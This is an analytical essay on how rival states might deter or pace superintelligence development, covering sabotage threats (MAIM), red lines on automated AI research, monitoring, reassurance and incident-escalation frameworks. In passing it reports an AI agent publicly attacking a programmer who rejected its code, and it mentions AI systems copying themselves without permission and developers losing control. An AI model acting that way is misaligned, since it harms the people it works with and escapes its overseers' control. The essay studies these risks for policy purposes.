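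The threat of sabotage concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it might design weapons that no other state could counter, while a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone, including its allies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would act to prevent it.

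Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for this general kind of sabotage: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's.

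The proposal also asks governments to keep the standoff stable by discussing which projects they would attack, accepting some inspection, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation, because the arrangement works only if each side can still sabotage the other's projects.

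Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, predicts that it will become "the default regime" and urges the United States to prepare for it.

### What would set off an attack

In its broadest form, the trigger is a rival's belief that a project poses an "unacceptable risk". The threatened country cannot check whether its project meets that condition, because the condition depends on what the rival believes. The rival also judges whether the condition has been met, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran.

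The most specific candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. An intelligence recursion is a much better proxy for superintelligence than a general term like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because it is an activity that is either happening or not.

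In practice, a laboratory can automate its research to varying degrees. If AI does a share *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research runs about 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast as before.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |
| 100% | no limit in this simple model |

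Real research would hit other limits, such as the time experiments take to run. But a laboratory that was 99 percent automated would move ten times as fast as one at 90 percent, and it might still claim that its work was permitted because it was not *fully* automated. A developer could also keep one engineer to approve each experiment and call the work AI-assisted.

The proposal also doesn't specify how large the fleet of AIs must be, how sure a rival must be before it acts, or what kind of evidence justifies each step on the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, so they evidently don't think they have solved it.

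### Is the line clear enough?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, makes the fullest case that it is not. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Abecassis agrees that states won't passively let a rival build superintelligence. He tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two more are that the threatening state is able to act and willing to do so. The last two are that the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and that the target responds to the prospect of harm at all.

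He finds the red line the weakest part. AI speeds up research gradually, so small steps can weaken this line as they do others. Moving the line back to models that could run a recursion doesn't help much, because a model that is very good at programming is probably also good at AI research. Its developers may not know how good it is until after training, and later improvements can add unforeseen abilities. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence than either of them.

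*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered the critics that September. It accepts that a threat tied to "AGI" would be too vague, but denies that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If the talks failed, the other side would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

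The legal comparison is weak because a court eventually decides what "reasonable" means, and no court would decide whether Chinese or American research had become a recursion. The point about mild sabotage is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's arguments, that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out an attack. Sabotage works as a message only if the target recognizes it as sabotage and can guess its purpose, but a laboratory that suffers an unexplained failure may simply conclude that its equipment broke.

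Their case for tolerating some vagueness is stronger. A government unsure where the line is may stay well back from it, and talks could narrow the uncertainty over time. But vagueness also encourages the small steps that Abecassis describes, as it may have done with Iran's enrichment to 60 percent.

The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would move. Abecassis thinks it could be too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Suppose a rival needs eight weeks to detect a recursion, three to decide and one to act. Those 12 weeks are short enough if the recursion takes six months, but far too long if it takes three weeks. If recursion does turn out to be fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would use better monitoring to support earlier red lines. Abecassis wants earlier lines in any case,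 drawn at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Those activities are easier to monitor, but restricting them would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI.

### What a rival can see

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a state crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will mostly watch computing power, chips and data centers, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

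The United States could therefore make both kinds of error. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a project that was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and learn of it only when China had a decisive lead.

DeepSeek shows that outsiders can misjudge a laboratory, but its R1 model is a weaker example of the second error than it looks, because it narrowed a gap without giving China a lead. A state making a bid for dominance would probably combine better algorithms with all the computing power it could get, and the computing power would still be visible. That may change. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that better algorithms, better hardware and the ability to spread training over many sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary.

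Arnold raises three further problems. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some have several sites. Spying can also provoke a crisis, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. In addition, a state that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information that understates its progress.

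Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. But they reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM adds measures to make that temptation less dangerous. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that a threat of sabotage will deter anyone while visibility stays poor.

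They also plan to improve visibility by using the threat of sabotage to push states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make a credible threat, and here it would need the threat to get the monitoring. He thinks the only way out may be to threaten other targets, including ones unconnected with AI, until the rival accepts inspections, which looks a lot like blackmail.

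The problem is perhaps not completely circular. Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so espionage could supply some evidence at the start. A state could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as its trigger, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea in 1993. But North Korea's safeguards agreement already obliged it to admit inspectors, and no state has accepted such an obligation for AI.

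### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

Some methods of sabotage would set a project back only briefly. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though he admits the sample is small.

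Destroying data centers would do more, but the effect probably wouldn't be permanent. The earlier example of a model getting under a compute threshold assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. On that assumption, a state that lost nine tenths of its computing power and never rebuilt it could still reach the same ability about three years and four months late, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. That delay might be long enough to negotiate an agreement, but it wouldn't remove the danger.

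Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised a more basic doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is successfully attacked. If the losses are the same, the state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A narrow red line partly answers this objection. A state that avoids only fully automated research keeps all its other AI, while a state that provokes an attack may also lose the data centers that run its ordinary services. The objection is much stronger if the line covers advanced AI in general. Abecassis's earlier lines would be easier to see, but a state would have less to lose by crossing them.

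Hendrycks and Khoja instead reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less risky research methods. And if it kept hardening its data centers and refusing to talk, others would have good evidence of its intentions. The last point is doubtful, because a state that only feared an unjustified attack would also harden its data centers, much as Iran might have refused inspectors after the strikes even if it had nothing to hide.

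### Would anyone dare?

The other question is whether a state would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is a normal, legal activity, while firing missiles at data centers is close to unthinkable. China's leaders would need to be very confident that American AI was about to dominate them before they risked war. They might reasonably prefer an uncertain loss of power to a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change once governments understand the stakes, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

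Both sides of this argument cite the American threat to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to show that a vague threat can deter. Wildeford and Delaney use the version in the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy to show that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If the threat works as well as its defenders believe, it weakens MAIM, because it would discourage the cyberattacks in the middle of MAIM's escalation ladder.

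Without those steps, a state's only options are minor interference and missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to happen anyway if leading projects become very resistant to hacking, perhaps with the help of AI systems that find and fix their flaws. A state could then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data center that might not contain the model it feared. They still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they cannot tell whether deterrence or the race is riskier. They add that deterrence could give safety researchers more time.

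### A closer relative than nuclear deterrence

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction mostly in name, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They describe the parallel as a teaching device and compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Strikes on a nuclear program | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A growing ability to build a bomb | A growing ability to automate AI research |
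| How others learn of it | They detect the missiles in flight | Inspections and spying, over months or years | Mainly spying, over an unknown period |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Delays the program | Delays the project |

Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for ordinary activity, and a state can wait for one because enough of its own weapons would survive to retaliate. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Cold War stability rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first over ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a possible failure in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so is tempted to attack first.

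Hendrycks and Khoja call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) pre-emption, but most of it is preventive action, with the difficulties that Levy, Debs and Monteiro describe. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics shouldn't fault MAIM for lacking secure retaliation or clear attribution. It should be compared with other preventive action. That comparison is less favorable to MAIM, because the strikes on Iran delayed enrichment but left inspectors unable to find the uranium.

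Mazarr would drop the threat altogether. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes something similar. Mazarr's plan includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which would make MAIM unworkable. The choice between MAIM and Mazarr's plan depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with no moment at which one state could dominate the rest. If so, threatening to attack at that moment is pointless and dangerous. But if a recursion could open a huge gap within months, resilience might not be enough.

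### Reassuring a frightened rival

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

Their model has two states. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B must choose whether to start a war to prevent it. B doesn't know whether A is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive A would gain *V* by exploiting its advantage, but would pay a penalty *m* if it had promised not to. It keeps the promise only if

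*m* ≥ *V*.

If domination is worth 100 and breaking the promise costs 30, an aggressive A still comes out 70 ahead, so B has no reason to believe the promise. Paying the 30 in advance would be even less convincing, because the money would be gone whatever A did later, and an aggressive state would be willing to spend it to avoid a war while it pursued domination.

The usual penalties for breaking a promise are probably much too small. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign rival, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. A rival that trusts the current president also has to worry about that president's successors, and about how great power may change a leader's intentions.

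The problem becomes easier when the rival is unsure of the danger. Suppose that B would lose 100 if A dominated it, and would lose 20 by fighting a preventive war that removed the threat. B should then attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone the power to dominate others, an 80 percent chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 60 percent chance that A would use it. The product is 24 percent, so B attacks. If A's efforts to reassure B lower the last estimate to 40 percent, the product falls to 16 percent and B waits. These numbers are invented to illustrate why partial reassurance could be enough.

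Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over a first strike. A law on Congress's role would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might not meet that definition.

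Rivals could easily confirm that Congress had passed a law, but it would only loosely constrain a determined president. A guarantee built into the AI itself would constrain the president more if it worked, but it would be very hard to check. A rival would have to verify that every advanced American model it knew of was unable or unwilling to help attack it, and that there were no models it didn't know of. Ruling out unknown models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A single inspection would not be enough, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

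One of the more speculative ideas, which partly avoids this trade-off, is for the United States to keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Others could count the chips, and the loss might be substantial. But an aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, and it could build more at home. Patell and Guest also discuss automatic penalties, citing the Iran snapback as a precedent. They accept that all these mechanisms are far from anything Washington would consider today.

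Restraint also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM. A promise not to use superintelligence against other countries does little to reassure them if its developers might lose control of it.

### What would have to be observable

A threat deters only if obeying it makes an attack less likely. Suppose sabotage would hit 80 percent of states that start a recursion and 10 percent of those that don't. Starting one then raises a state's risk by 70 percentage points. If rivals often mistake ordinary data centers for dangerous ones, and sabotage hits 60 percent of the states that don't start a recursion, the difference shrinks to 20 points. Sabotage is now more likely overall, but a state has much less reason to heed the threat. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as causing needless attacks.

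Rivals would need to know at least three things. The first is where the largest concentrations of computing power are, and they would need to be fairly confident that none are hidden. The second is how each one is used, especially how much of its computing power runs AI research that people no longer direct. The third is when a project stops, so that a state that backs down gets credit for it.

The first is partly visible already, because today's largest data centers use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide. The other two are not, because a building looks much the same from above whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. METR's team inside Anthropic probably comes closest to having the necessary access, but it is there at the company's invitation and covers only one developer. A foreign government would need comparable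 access, or evidence it trusted as much. Without that, the threat of sabotage might make a state hesitate to build a very large new data center, but it gives the state little reason not to automate research inside the ones it already has.

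## Proposals for AI triggers shared between states

Rival states could also agree in advance on what they will measure and whose findings they will accept, so that neither has to guess what would provoke the other. The hardest milestone to write into such an agreement is AI that automates AI research. It could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability, but it arrives gradually and mostly out of sight.

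### Where researchers would draw the line

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed on whether governments should set red lines for it, but almost all favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI is doing.

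Even supporters of red lines saw a problem with specifying them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would name what people fear, but inspectors could not measure such self-improvement. They could measure whether a model scores 90 percent on a fixed set of research tasks, but a model might reach that score and be harmless, or fall short and be dangerous. Any uranium bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, but no comparable physical law connects a test score to runaway progress.

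One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This argument for red lines is stronger between rival states than within one country, because a crude rule that both sides can check may be more useful to them than a sophisticated one that depends on the other side's judgment.

The interviews are a rough guide to opinion, because the 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample and one person sorted the answers into themes. Half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. If they are right, foreign governments will have few chances to test the models they most want to know about.

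### What a success rate could trigger

OpenAI has since published some of the figures the interviewees wanted companies to report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
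| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter tasks depends on which tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI cautioned. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, and at 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a treaty set a limit at, say, 50 percent, a company that gave its agents only these two kinds of work could, at those success rates, stay under the limit by giving them more of the second kind.

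| Share of tasks that are monitoring | Overall success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 60% | 57% |

The agents are equally capable in every row. A company could cross the limit by accident, or stay under it on purpose, by changing its assignments.

The 46 percent figure also does not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI said that high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

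Such figures can also change meaning when others report them. OpenAI reported that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds a day of work but may add no output.

A success rate that doubles in seven months is still a good reason to ask for more frequent reports, send in outside assessors or open talks, because these do little harm if the alarm is false. But it is too easy to manipulate, and too loosely tied to the danger, to justify a forced halt or an attack. A treaty would also need a common set of tasks and someone other than the company to score them, which may get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the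 relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, which are easier for outsiders to test than internal ones.

According to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted work in August on Astra, the model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A trigger that stops work on one named model may therefore slow a laboratory very little unless it also limits how the freed chips can be used.

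### A response window that shrinks

Suppose two countries agree to pause and one secretly resumes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long the other has to respond and finds that this window shrinks over time, even if both countries kept the agreement before the breach.

In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns or copies from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the simplest version, the catch-up time is

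*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

During a pause that both sides respect, *G* stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so *a* doubles every year. A follower that cheats after a year therefore starts from the same place but moves faster. In the simple formula, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to about eight.

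The table gives the times from the full model, in which better AI also speeds up research. The last column applies them to an invented procedure that takes seven months: four for inspectors to discover the secret program, two for an arbiter to decide (about as long as the Iran snapback takes), and one for the leader to restart its own work.

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up | Margin after a seven-month procedure |
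| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the pause | 12.00 months | 5 months |
| After 6 months | 10.25 months | 3 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months | 7 weeks |
| After 18 months | 7.10 months | 3 days |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months | more than 5 weeks too late |

This procedure would pass a test on the first day with time to spare, but two years later it would be too slow, even though neither country had broken a rule and the gap between their models had not changed. It would need a deadline that gets shorter over time, or the pause would have to end before the margin ran out. A fifteen-month delay, like the one between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 and its referral in September 2026, would be too long from the start.

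Inspectors need not be certain of catching a cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if the pause holds, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it gets caught in time and the race resumes. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating does not pay when

3.2 − 2.2*p* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *p* of at least 32 percent. This is encouraging for deterrence, though less so for safety, because a government that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three.

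As the window shrinks, inspectors need more monitoring effort to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time, about twice as much after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19, when the cost of monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperation. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the first day. If the countries also agree to match each other's safety research and can verify it, cooperation is worth more to both and lasts until about month 25.

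The dates depend heavily on the inputs. Gan says the payoffs are illustrative. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the seven-month procedure would never work. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive, although in its simulation the original leader still reaches the final milestone first.

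Two other assumptions matter more for the design of triggers. The first is that inspectors' findings are always true and public, so the model has no false alarms and no disputes like those over Iraq or Douma. The second is that the response to a breakout is to restart the race, which has to be a believable threat. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the scenario behind his model, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout during the first six months, so nothing enforces the agreement.

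The basic point is probably right despite these doubts, because a country with more chips can usually do research faster. It is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centers. That pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Limiting the number of new chips during the pause would delay the problem but cost both countries much more.

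### Sorting incidents

States could also agree to respond to particular events, which are easier to establish than a gradual change in research. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, using AI rules as they stood in April 2026 and older systems for disease outbreaks and banking failures. Assessors apply eight criteria in order:

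1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within the scope of the rules, or exempt, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
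6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The three outcomes are "escalate", which means governments need to coordinate; "alert", which means they should share information or offer help; and "discard", which means no international response is needed. Anything that meets the third criterion is escalated at once, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox.

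They then tried the procedure on ten documented incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the planting of Russian disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
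| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The fourth criterion was the most useful. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 deepfakes an hour, and no single image would have justified an international response. However, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any one category on the framework's numerical scale, so the decision to escalate them seems to have rested partly on the assessors' judgment. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Ten cases are also too few to show how often the procedure would raise false alarms.

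The excluded cases show how much a trigger shared by rival states would miss. The targeting systems were excluded because the framework accepts existing military exemptions, yet a rival's military AI is among the things governments fear most. The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In cases like that, the best evidence is often in the developer's records, and the developer has little incentive to volunteer it. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting for this reason.

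They also point out that some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger set off by any such harm would always be on. Banks deal with a similar problem by tolerating a normal level of fraud and investigating when losses rise above it. The same approach might suit automated research, where a sudden jump in the rate of progress would be easier to agree on than when automation began.

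### Limits on the pace of development

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues offered four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They wrote the options as American rules but want them to become international as early as possible.

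The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. It leaves most of the details to them.

| Proposal | What is measured | Who decides | Default | How the limit changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Whether companies are still improving their models | The US government | The pause continues | The government replaces it with one of the next two |
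| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | Auditors inside the companies check the shares, and the government sets them | The minimums stay in force | The government adjusts them as measured capabilities rise |
| Older models only | The age of models used for AI research, perhaps nine months or more | Auditors | Newer models stay off limits | It moves forward by itself as models age |
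| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk, for example under 1% a month of an existential catastrophe | Independent assessors estimate the risk, and the government sets the ceiling | Unclear if assessors disagree | With each new assessment |
| Global Call | Left to negotiators | Left to governments | None | Left to negotiators |

The minimum shares leave only 5 percent of a company's computing power for making models more capable, but this limit weakens as the company's total grows. If the total doubles every six months, after 20 months that 5 percent equals about half of all the computing power the company started with. To keep the limit strict, the minimum shares have to rise or the total has to stop growing.

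Lifland and colleagues suggest using a combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to decide when to adjust them. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 90 percent confidence range for one of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, runs from 133 to 138. The uncertainty about a single model can equal about four months of progress, enough for two governments that distrust each other to disagree over the score.

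The rule about older models has an advantage in agreements between states because nobody has to vote to update it. Auditors would still need to determine when a company is using a model for AI research, and whether extra training has turned an old model into a new one.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling is ideal if governments can implement it well, because it would let companies advance whenever they can do so safely. But they accept that relying on subjective estimates makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The example figure of 1 percent a month is also less cautious than it sounds, since it adds up to a risk of about 11 percent over a year and 45 percent over five years.

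Gan's model gives countries a reason to adopt these limits jointly instead of alone. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe in the model is 80 percent. It rises to 97 percent if only the leading country adds a risk ceiling, and to 87 percent if only the leading country requires research to use older models. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival catches up. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly, and one version lowers the probability to 41 percent. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but they show that the best rule for one country may be a bad one while its rival keeps racing. Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. Gan's model already includes that effect, and both rules still raise the probability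 of catastrophe.

The Global Call leaves these technical disputes to others, which probably helped it attract signatures from Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its organizers have suggested limits such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. Those are easier to agree on than a limit on automated research, although self-copying would be hard to verify. The Global Call's weakness is that it sets no consequences if governments ignore it. By early December 2026, with less than a month left before its deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

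### Too early or too late

Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that early limits would block useful work. One said that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial development, while a line drawn too late would be useless. Another thought companies might automate AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have sacrificed progress for nothing. OpenAI says that automated researchers could also work on safety and on defenses against dangerous AI.

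The objection is strongest against a long pause and weaker against minimum shares, which would leave existing models available to customers and reserve a quarter of computing power for safety research. Some people close to the technology also think it is time for limits. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

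An expiry date would let a limit lapse if it proved unnecessary, but it would also let whichever rival wanted to resume AI development first end the agreement by refusing to renew it, much as Russia ended the UN's investigations in Syria. A limit that loosens on a fixed schedule unless both sides agree to change it would avoid this problem, but the schedule would depend on a forecast of AI progress made years in advance.
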